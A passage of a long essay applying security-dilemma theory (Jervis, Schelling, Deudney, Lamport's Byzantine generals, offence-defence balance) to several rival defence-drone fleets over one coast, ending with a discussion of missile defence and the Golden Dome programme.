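B has to act on a 10% suspicion only if waiting for better evidence is too dangerous. Suppose that 2% of A's unexplained launches are attacks on B, and that a certain radar pattern appears in 90% of attacks and 15% of harmless launches. When the pattern appears, the chance of an attack is about 11%, so B strikes. With more time, B could run a second, independent check that is equally accurate. That check would find no sign of attack in about 77% of alarms. In those cases, the chance of an attack would fall to 1.4% and B would not strike. B would then strike after fewer than one in four alarms instead of after every one.

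Jervis makes a similar comparison between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states early. Three fleets over one coast are all in Austria's position, because none can safely wait for the others to make their intentions clear.

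Better protection for the fleets would also help. If B's interceptors could survive a first attack, so that being struck meant a loss of 20 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. Schelling argued that when each side's forces can survive and hit back, neither is strongly tempted to strike first or has much need to react to a possible false alarm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. By the same logic, A should consider paying for B's bunkers and sensors.

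This remedy protects weapons first, as Schelling acknowledged, and relies on the threat of retaliation to protect people. Drexler's ideal shield couldn't be used to threaten retaliation, because it couldn't serve as a weapon. Armoured hangars would leave the port as exposed as before.

### Restraint that others can believe

Booth and Wheeler quote Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Given the losses above, a controller who took this literally would always strike. Glaser rejects the advice because it can lead a state into needlessly provocative policies. Booth and Wheeler add that a peaceful state can never fully convince others of its intentions. But to hold back, B only needs to believe that the chance of an attack is below 10%.

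A promise alone won't reassure a rival, since an aggressor can make one too. In the collection that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo credit Jervis and Schelling as among the first to recognize that a signal is credible only if it has a downside for the sender. That downside has to be greater for an aggressor than for a peaceful state. Suppose B thinks there is a 12% chance that A is hostile, and A can move its interceptors to bases an hour from the coast. A peaceful controller would do this 70% of the time, but a hostile one only 10%, because it would spoil a surprise attack. If A moves them, B's estimate falls to about 2%. If A refuses, the estimate rises to 29%, even though a peaceful A might have refused out of fear.

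But A could then do nothing about drones that will reach the city in ten minutes. A could instead cut its fleet from 500 interceptors to 300, and any two shields could still contain the third. C has less room to cut. If it went from 300 to 100, B and C would have only 450 interceptors against A's 500 and could no longer contain A.

Glaser also lists reasons why a state that wants only security might buy offensive weapons, such as a commitment to defend allies or a need to retake lost territory. Shields that have to shut down a rogue at its own bases would need offensive weapons too. Others could therefore infer little about a controller's motives from the fact that it bought them, and without them its shield could not do part of its job.

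Public rules could make a buildup look more suspicious. Andrew Kydd used game theory to study spirals and found, in Glaser's summary, that one can start if B believes A may already feel safe. A has an innocent reason to arm only if it is afraid. If A has read B's code, checked that it is harmless and still buys more interceptors, B can no longer attribute the purchase to fear.

Jervis recommends a more gradual approach. Inspection can relieve immediate fears and give warning of later dangers, and a series of small exchanges lets each side see whether the other has kept its word before risking much. The controllers could each withdraw ten interceptors, inspect each other's withdrawals, and then withdraw ten more. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Wheeler objects that trust based on self-interest isn't really trust, since it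 lasts only until someone has a better reason to cheat. Such trust would still be enough for the shields' controllers as long as the incentives to cooperate held.

### Rivals who want more than safety

The spiral model assumes that the parties mainly want to be safe. Herz didn't think that fear explained every conflict, and used Nazi Germany as an example of ambition. The case for several shields likewise assumes that someone will eventually capture one and use it for conquest. When that happens, the other controllers are right to be suspicious, and reassurance would only delay their response.

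Much therefore depends on how often a suspicious launch is a real attack. The earlier estimate of a 10% chance of capture per decade means about one capture a century for each shield. If a shield also makes one ambiguous but harmless launch a month, and the others mistake one in a hundred for an attack, they will wrongly attack it about once a decade. On these invented figures, there would be about ten wrongful attacks for every capture. The actual rate of such mistakes would have to be measured, but air-defence forces have misidentified aircraft in the past. Shields might also prevent some captures, which this count would leave out.

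Jervis himself came to doubt that a security dilemma had caused the Cold War. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), he concluded that its root was a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help, so they wouldn't accept the existing order. American leaders would gladly have kept that order, but they didn't believe it could last and often tried to reduce Soviet power. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, in which no available arrangement would make both sides feel safe, even if both would give up expansion in return for safety. Better diplomacy can't do much about such a dilemma. Gavin recalls that when he asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, Jervis replied with questions of his own.

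Jervis still thought that the arms competition may have been partly a security dilemma, especially after the mid-1960s, when both sides could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and organized for attack, although Jervis found no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950. Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States expanded its nuclear forces, which threatened the Soviet Union. A defensive Soviet posture could have reassured the West much earlier, as Mikhail Gorbachev eventually realized.

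Cold War crises also count against the most pessimistic prediction about shields. Fear made leaders on both sides more careful, and Jervis notes that neither side pushed the other as hard as it could have. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey when he probably didn't have to, and Khrushchev accepted the secrecy when he probably could have demanded a public promise. But they had days to exchange letters and reconsider. Over the port, the controllers would have ten minutes, so any similar caution would have to be written into the rules before the drones took off.

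## The case for binding the shields with shared rules

A shield's cautious rules offer no lasting protection if its controller can quickly rewrite them. A third position therefore holds that several shields are safe only if their controllers bind them together, so that none can use serious force without agreement from some of the others. This is meant to stop a rogue shield from firing at all. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson also want the parties to agree on rules in advance, but in their design a rogue shield can still fire, and the others then fight it.

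### Between anarchy and hierarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney's republican security theory is a general theory of this kind. It starts from two dangers: people have to fear one another when nobody is in charge, and they have to fear whoever is in charge when somebody is. The usual choice is between anarchy, where no authority keeps order, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination. In *The Philadelphian System*, Deudney (1995) proposed a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which the parties keep order by restraining one another. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, quotes his definition: "the arrangement of institutions necessary to prevent simultaneously anarchy and hierarchy."

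Deudney cites John Locke's remark that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under that of 100,000 single men. That is a good argument against a single shield. But Locke's single men had swords and muskets. If each could release an engineered pathogen, a person might well be worse off under the 100,000.

The theory allows for this, because the danger of anarchy depends on how much harm people can do to one another. As weapons reach further, the area that needs a common order grows. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Bounding Power*, Deudney's later book, security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint. Deudney says this government would not need "to centralize and monopolize violence capacity" (quoted in Reilly 2020, *The Long View*).

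Restraints can be natural or designed. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, gives a geographical barrier as an example of a natural restraint. No such barrier separates three fleets over the same coast, so their controllers would have to design the restraints.

Deudney also quotes the American politician John C. Calhoun, who distinguished the power of acting from the power of "preventing or arresting action". If the shields are merely suspicious of one another, B and C have only the power of acting, and can stop A only by shooting. Binding them with shared rules gives them the power of preventing, so they can block A without a battle and lift the block if they were wrong.

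### The American union, 1787 to 1861

Deudney's main example is the United States before the Civil War. He argues that the union wasn't a real state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, and that its members had too little autonomy to form a system of states like Europe's.

The militia shows how Americans divided military power. According to a University of Louisville account of the ratification debate, many of them feared a permanent professional army, which their political tradition regarded as a tool of tyrants. The Constitution still let Congress raise an army and provide for calling out the militia "to execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions", but it left the states to appoint the militia's officers and train its members. An article on the history site Bunk calls this a "stunning power grab" because the states kept only those two powers.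 In practice, they may have kept more. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, points to laws and customs that hindered presidents from using local troops without local consent, and some states asserted control of their militias against federal orders.

If a militia can refuse orders, it may refuse good ones. When debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays, the state's militia would not suppress them, and Deudney notes that this increased support for a stronger union. The Constitutional Convention also considered two equal executives, like Rome's consuls. But Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army under two consuls at Cannae, and the memory of that defeat helped persuade the delegates that forces in the field need one commander. They divided the power to raise and call out troops, but not the power to direct them in battle. For the shields, this precedent supports voting on rules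 beforehand more than voting while the drones are in the air.

The union also relied on a balance between North and South. The political scientist Barry Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes an informal rule under which each section had the same number of states. Each had eight by 1796, and Congress then admitted states in pairs until 1850. The balance gave the South a veto, so northern attacks on slavery could not succeed and most Northerners did not attempt them. Each expansion into new territory raised the question of how to extend the rule. Compromises settled it in 1820 and 1850, but attempts to reach another in 1861 failed. By then many in each section feared that the other had taken permanent control of the federal government.

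Mutual restraint lasted about seventy years and ended in a civil war. It depended on a balance that every new state could upset, much as every new fleet could upset a balance among shields. Either section could still raise an army, and the veto made fighting less attractive only as long as both sections expected it to hold.

While the arrangement held, it protected slavery. A veto can block the correction of a terrible abuse as easily as it blocks a new one. Restraint among the members also didn't help people outside the arrangement, and Deudney himself mentions the union's many aggressions against Native American peoples. People who live under the shields but have no say over them would be similarly unprotected.

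Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the idea that the American system could work internationally, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*. Inoguchi asks how the world could reach such a union without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to prevent. Supporters of shields have a partial answer, since the controllers could build restraints into the machines before deploying any. But the controllers would still have to get through the dangerous period before deployment, when each has reason to fear that another will deploy first.

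### Dividing a single decision

One way to bind the shields is to split authority, so that different parties sense, decide and act. Over the port, A could run the radars and air samplers, B the rule that classifies what they detect, and C the interceptors. C's interceptors would take off only if B ordered it and a report from A supported the order. Someone who captured B would then have no interceptors and could not get C to launch by inventing an attack.

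Someone who captured A would do better, because a false report of a pathogen could lead B and C to act in good faith. Capturing C might also be enough, if C's mechanics could launch the interceptors without an order. Any one of the three could prevent a rightful launch by doing nothing. If each has a 10% chance of capture in a decade, there is a 27% chance that someone captures at least one of them, compared with 10% for a single controller.

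The chain would be sturdier if each stage had several parties and only some of them had to agree. A **k-of-n rule** requires at least *k* of *n* separate parties to agree before acting. Let *c* be the number of captured parties, and assume they work together to approve every wrongful action and refuse every rightful one.

- The captured controllers can't act wrongfully by themselves if *c* is less than *k*.
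- The honest controllers, of whom there are *n* − *c*, can still act rightfully if *c* is at most *n* − *k*.

With five controllers, the choice of *k* has these effects.

| Approvals needed | Most captures at which wrongful action is blocked | Most captures at which rightful action is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Requiring approval from three of five controllers is the balanced choice, because two captured controllers can neither authorise abuse on their own nor block a defence. Requiring a fourth approval gives more protection against abuse, but then two captured controllers can block every defence. In general, preventing both abuse and blocking when *f* controllers are captured takes 2*f* + 1 controllers.

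If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being captured per decade, the chance that three or more are captured in a decade is about 0.9%. If one approval were enough, the chance that somebody could abuse the shield would be 41%. Requiring all five would reduce the chance of abuse to one in 100,000, but there would be a 41% chance that somebody could block every launch.

Buterin's chip for AI hardware needs unanimous approval from three bodies. This rule suits the chip because stopping the computers is supposed to be the safe outcome. Unanimity would be a poor choice for a shield, because it isn't safe to leave the shield undeployed while a pathogen drifts toward a city.

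The figures assume that honest controllers vote correctly and on time. If two of the five are captured, they need to fool only one honest controller to get three votes. If one of the other three has to consult its allies for an hour, a rightful launch cannot happen in time. Voting can also reduce chance errors if the errors are unrelated.

This arithmetic doesn't require more than one fleet. Suppose A, B and C bring in two more controllers, D and E, and fit every interceptor with a lock that opens only when three of the five approve. The three fleets then amount to a single shield under shared control, which is the limiting case of binding. A's interceptors can't attack B's by mistake, because A can't release them alone. But B can't release its own interceptors alone to stop A either, so the check on abuse now consists of controllers refusing to approve a release.

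### When A and B accuse each other

The rule works as described if one trustworthy lock counts the votes. If each fleet counts them for itself, captured controllers can give different fleets different answers.

Suppose D and E are captured. Of the three honest controllers, A votes to launch, and B and C vote to hold. D and E tell A that they vote to launch, but tell B and C that they vote to hold. A counts three votes in favour and launches. B and C count only one, so A's launch looks to them like a rogue attack, and they may shoot. The honest controllers collide even though all three have obeyed the voting rule.

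Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this kind of failure in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can lie about what someone else said.

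With three parties, even one traitor makes this impossible. Let A be the commander and send an order to B and C, who then compare what they received. C gets an order to launch, but B reports that A's order was to hold. There are two possible explanations:

- A is honest and ordered both to launch, but B is captured and is lying about it.
- A is captured and ordered C to launch and B to hold, and B is telling the truth.

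A and B each accuse the other of lying. C receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which to believe. It must launch in both, because in the first case A is honest and C must obey it. By the same reasoning, B must follow the order A sent it, whatever C reports. So in the second case C launches and B holds, although both are honest. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

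The same limit applies to larger groups. If six parties could tolerate two traitors, then three parties could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, which is impossible. Tolerating *f* traitors with unsigned messages therefore requires at least 3*f* + 1 parties, or four for one traitor and seven for two. The bound holds even if the lieutenants need only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

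Four parties can cope with one traitor by repeating what they hear. A sends its order to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what A said, and each follows the majority. If D lies, B and C each still have two correct reports against one false one. If A is the traitor, the other three are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they all do the same thing. Each order takes 9 messages. The procedure for seven parties and two traitors takes 156, which computers could still exchange quickly.

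Signatures remove the need for the extra parties. Suppose that nobody can forge an honest party's signature or alter a signed message undetected. If A signs an order to launch for C and an order to hold for B, B and C can compare them, see that A is the traitor, and apply the same fallback rule, such as staying on the ground. B can't invent an order from A, because it can't forge A's signature. Three parties can now cope with one traitor. Five controllers are again enough for a three-of-five vote when two are captured, because every honest controller can end up with the same list of votes.

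Signatures don't make a report true, since a captured controller can sign the same false radar report for everyone. Lamport and colleagues, whose research was partly funded by the US Army's missile-defence programme, point out that their method only ensures that all working computers use the same input. They recommend that a missile defence have several radars as well as several computing sites. C's own radar would help in the dispute between A and B, since it could show who took off first, but it couldn't show what A's air samplers had detected.

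The results also assume that messages arrive. On the night of the insecticide, C jammed the radio links to calm the situation. With the links down, an honest controller could look just like one that refused to answer.

### A lock on one's own weapons

A voting rule binds a shield only if the shield physically can't launch without the votes. If A's controller has an override, the vote is only advisory, and anyone who captures A gets the override too. Without an override, A gives up part of the independence that was the reason for having several shields. B could then attack A while persuading two other controllers to withhold the approval A needs to launch.

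I. e., the independence moves from the weapons to the keyholders.

Supporters can reply that this is a fair exchange, because someone who wants to misuse the force now has to capture three controllers instead of one. That answers the fear of capture well, but it won't reassure a controller who mainly fears the other four.

The lock also doesn't have to be perfect. A's engineers could probably remove it eventually, since the interceptors sit in A's own hangars. But if refitting 500 interceptors took three weeks and inspectors visited every few days, A could no longer attack without warning. B would then have much less reason to strike on a 10% suspicion. The danger would return in a crisis, when each controller might start removing its locks for fear that the others already had.

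Inspection depends on honest inspectors. In a 2007 review, Reilly criticises Deudney for relying on procedures instead of virtue, and observes that "The world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions." A mechanical lock relies less on the restraint of the person who wants to launch, but it still depends on people to build it, maintain it and report tampering. A single flaw in a shared lock could also unlock or disable every fleet at once.

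A partial lock would keep some independence. Each controller might be free to launch 50 interceptors alone but need three votes to launch more. If someone captured A, B and C could answer its 50 interceptors with 100 of their own without waiting for a vote. Fifty interceptors could deal with a small intrusion, but probably not with two thousand drones, so the controllers would still have to vote before responding fully to the most worrying attacks.

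### Deadlock and the power to write the rules

Those votes may not come in time. With ten minutes to decide, one captured controller, one slow alliance and one honest doubter could keep all three fleets on the ground. The controllers could require fewer votes for actions that do little harm, perhaps two of five to jam a drone's radio and four of five to attack another controller's base. They could also agree on a default for when no majority forms. Lamport and colleagues, for example, have lieutenants retreat when no order arrives. Aviation uses precedence rules to settle some conflicts between commands. But any default will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker who knows that deadlock means inaction has a reason to cause it.

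A more thorough remedy is to vote on the rules months ahead and let the machines apply them within the ten minutes. This is close to what the American founders did when they divided the power to call out troops but left command in the field to one person. However, voting on rules in advance makes whoever writes them extremely powerful. If three of the five controllers were captured, they could change the rules to classify the port's own police drones as a threat, and the honest controllers' machines would attack the drones without anyone ordering it.

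The controllers could require four votes for any change and publish each change thirty days before it took effect. Three captured controllers could not change anything on their own, and the honest ones would have time to find any trick hidden in a proposed change. But two captured controllers could block every update, including one that added a newly discovered pathogen to the library. Emergency updates would need a faster procedure, which would be the obvious target for abuse.

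The last safeguard would be a right to leave, since a captured majority could otherwise keep a controller disarmed. That right would need limits, because if a controller could remove its locks whenever it disliked a vote, the rules would bind only those who already agreed with them. Deudney notes that before the Civil War, Calhoun held that the peoples of the states had kept their sovereignty, while Daniel Webster held that it belonged to a national majority. The shields' controllers could settle the terms of leaving in advance by requiring a year's notice, during which the locks stay on and inspections continue. A controller that feared an attack within the year would still have a strong reason to break the agreement.

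## Whether a defence can be told apart from a weapon

A controller would have little reason to break an agreement out of fear if the other shields couldn't hurt it. The arguments so far have assumed that interceptors able to stop a rogue can also destroy an innocent neighbour. Jervis thought this varies with the weapons, and that the security dilemma can be severe or almost absent depending on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether the available technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. The other is distinguishability, or whether observers can tell defensive forces and postures from offensive ones.

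### What a dollar of defence buys

One of Jervis's two tests of the balance is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose B can offset 100 new interceptors in A's fleet with 50 of its own, because defenders have better cover. A adds 100, B adds 50, A adds 25 in reply, and the race fades out after they have bought about 200 between them. If B needed 150 to offset A's 100, A would need 225 to offset those, and the race would have no natural end.

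The other test compares attacking with waiting to be attacked, given the existing forces. Jervis adds that it matters where the weapons are vulnerable. A neighbour is tempted to strike first if drones are easy to destroy in their hangars, but not if they are easy to destroy only on their way to a target. The two tests can therefore give different results. If interceptors are easy to shoot down in flight, defending against them is cheap, but a surprise attack on full hangars might still win the war quickly.

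Leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, European governments remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars and expected the attacker to win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis writes that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, that a mistaken belief in easy conquest brings the same dangers, and that the belief is more common than the reality. Nobody has fought a war between shields, so the shields' controllers would have to judge the balance from simulations or from the most recent drone war.

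### Four worlds over one coast

Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds. For overlapping shields, they suggest the following.

| | Attacking has the advantage | Defending has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers can't tell defensive forces from offensive ones | Arms races and pressure to shoot first; frequent collisions | Shields alarm one another, but each can afford to wait; fewer collisions |
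| Observers can tell them apart | Peaceful controllers can show that they are peaceful; new attack forces give warning | Shields are safe from one another, and a captured one can't defeat the rest |

Jervis calls the top left world "doubly dangerous" because peaceful states there buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to keep what they have. He thought Europe before the First World War came close to it, though he admits his theory can't easily explain why the powers avoided war in several earlier crises. The three fleets over the port seem to belong there too, because their interceptors are all alike and can reach the other fleets' bases, and an attack takes minutes.

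If defence had the advantage, the fleets would still look threatening, but B could withstand an attack and would not need to act on a 10% suspicion. Jervis thought most periods of history were like this, because attackers usually had to get past fortifications, and the defenders' armies and mobile guns could also support an attack.

Capturing a defence system is less useful when observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Someone who took over a purely defensive shield would have to build attack drones before attacking, and the controllers of the other systems could see this and respond. But if attacking were much cheaper than defending, even an honest controller might decide that it could not afford a purely defensive fleet.

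In the bottom right world, defence systems pose almost no threat to one another. Jervis thought Europe could have been like this in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their weapons.

### Weapons that are hard to sort

The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis quotes him and gives examples that are hard to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its army. Tanks led the German breakthrough in 1940, but a reserve of French tanks could have cut it off. Even a fort can guard one border while its owner's army crosses another. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries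 of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border.

The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied to Madariaga that people could still class many weapons as offensive or defensive even if nobody could draw a fine line between the two. Most delegates agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker because they break through fortifications. Jervis mostly sides with Simon. Russia's broad railway gauge, for example, made it harder for neighbours to supply an invasion of Russia and for Russia to supply an invasion of them.

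Other critics object to the idea of a balance. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars used the term to mean several things and disagreed about which periods had favoured the attacker. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) reports that Keir Lieber and others tested whether the balance could explain who won battles and how often wars broke out, and concluded that it could not. Van Evera's three case studies, of Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, support the theory. But he counts geography, diplomacy and social structure as parts of the balance, along with technology. His critics say that this makes the balance impossible to measure, and makes the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy nearly true by definition.

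Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to make the offence-defence balance measurable. They defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces, assuming both sides use their forces as well as they can. They thought they could estimate this ratio because military analysts already estimate how campaigns would go. Critics answered that the definition ignores how the two sides' choices affect each other and mixes in power and skill.

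Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive. He had argued earlier that we can ask whether a technology makes attack easier overall without sorting weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. That seems right, since the cost ratio could favour defenders even if both fleets flew identical drones. But the difficulty of sorting weapons is still a serious problem for distinguishability. Lynn-Jones also recommends giving up the search for a single balance, because the balance may differ from one pair of states to another, or between a region and the world. A's fleet might defend itself well against B, badly against B and C together, and not at all against a computer attack on its radars.

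### More defence than the neighbours have offence

In the 1980s, some European researchers tried to design armies that could defend their own territory well but would be nearly useless abroad. They called this non-offensive defence. A typical proposal replaced massed tanks with small, scattered infantry units that had anti-tank missiles, prepared obstacles and little transport. Charles Glaser notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that this work took the same basic approach as Jervis's theory, apparently without drawing on it directly.

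The Danish peace researcher Anders Boserup gave the idea a simple condition, which is that each side's defence should exceed the other's offence:

defence of A > offence of B, and defence of B > offence of A.

Two sides with equal forces may still be able to conquer each other. If A and B each have an offensive strength of 8 and a defensive strength of 6, each can conquer the other. If each converts 3 points of offence into defence, both have an offensive strength of 5 and a defensive strength of 9, and neither can conquer the other. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing and assault-landing units. An army that only means to hold its ground needs those units less than an invader does.

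In an older case, distance satisfied the condition. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". If the American fleet had a strength of 10 and the Japanese fleet 6, and crossing the ocean halved a fleet's strength, the Americans would attack with 5 against 6, and the Japanese with 3 against 10. The arrangement made both sides safer, but it couldn't last once Japan later decided to expand into Southeast Asia.

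Defence systems A, B and C cover the same coast, with no ocean between them. A must also be able to withstand B and C together, so its defence must exceed their combined offence. But the containment condition requires that B and C together be able to defeat A. Both requirements can be met only if A is harder to defeat when it is at peace than when it is attacking.

### Strong at home, weak when attacking

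Jervis found a possible example in the years after the First World War. France had promised to protect its allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany from the west. An army able to do that might also threaten a peaceful Germany. In principle, however, France could have been strong enough to defeat Germany while the German armies were busy in the east, but too weak to defeat it if they had stayed at home.

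In an invented example of how this might work for the shields, A's home defence has a strength of 10, which falls to 6 when A sends part of its fleet to attack somebody. B and C have a combined attacking strength of 8, so they can't overcome A's defence while its fleet is at home, but they can shut A down if it attacks. They can check A without threatening it or having to guess its intentions, because A's own attack creates the weakness.

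Jervis considered this balance very hard to achieve, especially because states usually calculate conservatively. The French case was largely hypothetical, since France didn't intend to keep its promise once Germany became strong. For the shields, suppose that each side wants to be 50% stronger than the force it has to beat. A faces an offence of 8, so it wants a home defence of 12, of which 7.2 would remain during an attack. B and C then want 10.8, so A wants 16.2, and both requirements keep rising without end.

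Whether everyone can be satisfied depends on the size of the margin. If each side wants *m* times the strength it has to beat, A's home defence must be at least *m* times the others' offence, and their offence must be at least 0.6*m* times A's home defence. Both are possible only if 0.6*m*² is no more than 1, so *m* cannot exceed about 1.29. The controllers could all have a safety margin of 25%, but not one of 30%. Real governments have quarrelled over differences about this small. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted seven heavy cruisers for every ten American ones, and the United States insisted on six. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would leave the Americans able to attack.

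The margin could be wider if attacking took away more of A's home defence. If only 30% remained during an attack, everyone could have a margin of about 80%. Single-use interceptors would help, because A couldn't send them out and then bring them home. But weapons that reassure the neighbours can also make a rogue harder to stop. Fixed guns are among the most clearly defensive weapons, yet they would narrow the margin because they would keep guarding A's base while its drones attacked the port.

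A defence system is also less able to protect itself while its interceptors are away. On the night of the insecticide, A sent interceptors out in good faith, which left it with 6 at home against B and C's 8. B and C could have destroyed A just when they were most likely to misunderstand it.

### Missile defence

Missile defence is the largest real attempt to build something like an active shield, and governments have argued for more than fifty years about whether it is defensive. Suppose countries A and B each have 400 nuclear missiles, and A builds a defence that can stop 50. If B attacks with everything, 350 missiles get through. But if A strikes first and destroys 360 of B's missiles, A can stop the remaining 40. The defence barely protects A from a full attack, but it could make it much safer for A to strike first. Jervis therefore counts city defences as offensive weapons when each side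 relies on the threat of retaliation. Warning systems and hardened missile silos are defensive, because they help a country retaliate without making a first strike easier.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one, and banned missile defences in space. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to defend the whole American population. Its best-known design, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) report, describes the current American programme as more or less the same idea 35 years later.

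Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed in 1985 that the United States deploy such a defence only if it could survive an attack and expanding it cost less than adding the missiles needed to beat it. These conditions closely match Jervis's two tests, and both are hard for orbital interceptors to meet.

Most orbiting interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. In one of FPRI's scenarios, covering a base with four North Korean launchers takes more than 5,000 interceptors. At a deliberately low price of $1.3 million each, they would cost $6.5 billion, not counting launch, and about a fifth of them would need replacing every year. Each North Korean missile would have to cost more than $1.6 billion to match that initial expense, although the same interceptors would also pass over other countries' missiles. Against Russia's new Sarmat missile, whose engines burn longer, a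 constellation might cost only about $4 billion to set up, but most of the warheads would get through.

Orbital interceptors are also vulnerable to one another. A weapon that can hit a missile during the few minutes its engines burn can probably also hit a satellite, which follows a predictable path for years. If two powers had such systems, whichever fired first might destroy the other's interceptors and keep its own. Soviet planners prepared cheaper countermeasures to SDI, including ground-launched anti-satellite weapons, lasers, space mines and additional offensive missiles. Chinese officials reportedly planned to copy these measures.

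The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear delivery systems as a direct response (Lamb and Grego, 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*). This sequence is what the security dilemma predicts, although Russia might have built some of the systems anyway and Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington.

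President Trump ordered the current programme, Golden Dome, in January 2025 to protect the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before their launch, which makes the programme look more like preparation for a first strike. In May 2025 the Russian and Chinese governments called the programme "deeply destabilizing" and accused Washington of seeking that capability, according to *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025). They also accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons. *The end of nuclear arms control?*, from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, objects that their statement didn't refer to any of the international documents that set out this principle.

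New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, Xi Jinping and Putin issued another joint statement, which called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* reports that they also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for a landmark nuclear treaty.

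The programme's supporters reply that the threats came first. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that existing defences can't handle the missiles Russia and China now have, and that cheaper launches and better sensors make a layered defence achievable. Lamb and Grego expect such a defence to fail but think it will be dangerous anyway, because rivals respond to what a defence might one day do. An ambitious goal and a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars may be enough to make those rivals build more warheads.

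In October 2026 China tried to shoot down a missile with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. Five months earlier, China had condemned the American plan to build such weapons. The test alarmed American officials, who saw the weapon as a threat to their satellites, although their own government wants to put hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit. Each government seems to recognise the danger in the other's interceptors more readily than in its own. An American proposal in FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) recommends considering how existing missile-defence interceptors could threaten Russian satellites, which suggests that the danger is real.

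The test also shows how little outsiders can learn by watching. Chinese state media had described the satellite, Shiyan-33, as a scientific craft for exploring the space environment. Commercial satellites photographed it from about 50 and 100 kilometres away, and the pictures showed solar panels, star trackers and what looked like movable thrusters, none of which is unique to weapons. Novelly (2026) reports in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* that satellite watchers missed the test when it happened. The tracking company LeoLabs later reviewed its data and found minor signs of unusual behaviour on two dates, but not enough evidence to link them to a weapons test.

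A single component can make the difference between an instrument and a weapon. In the 2000s the US Missile Defense Agency planned a satellite that would track missiles and fire a small projectile at a warhead. Critics called it a step toward weapons in orbit, and the agency dropped the projectile. The satellite was launched in 2007 with a sensor and a communications laser. Another spacecraft, Clementine, carried much of the Brilliant Pebbles technology to the Moon.

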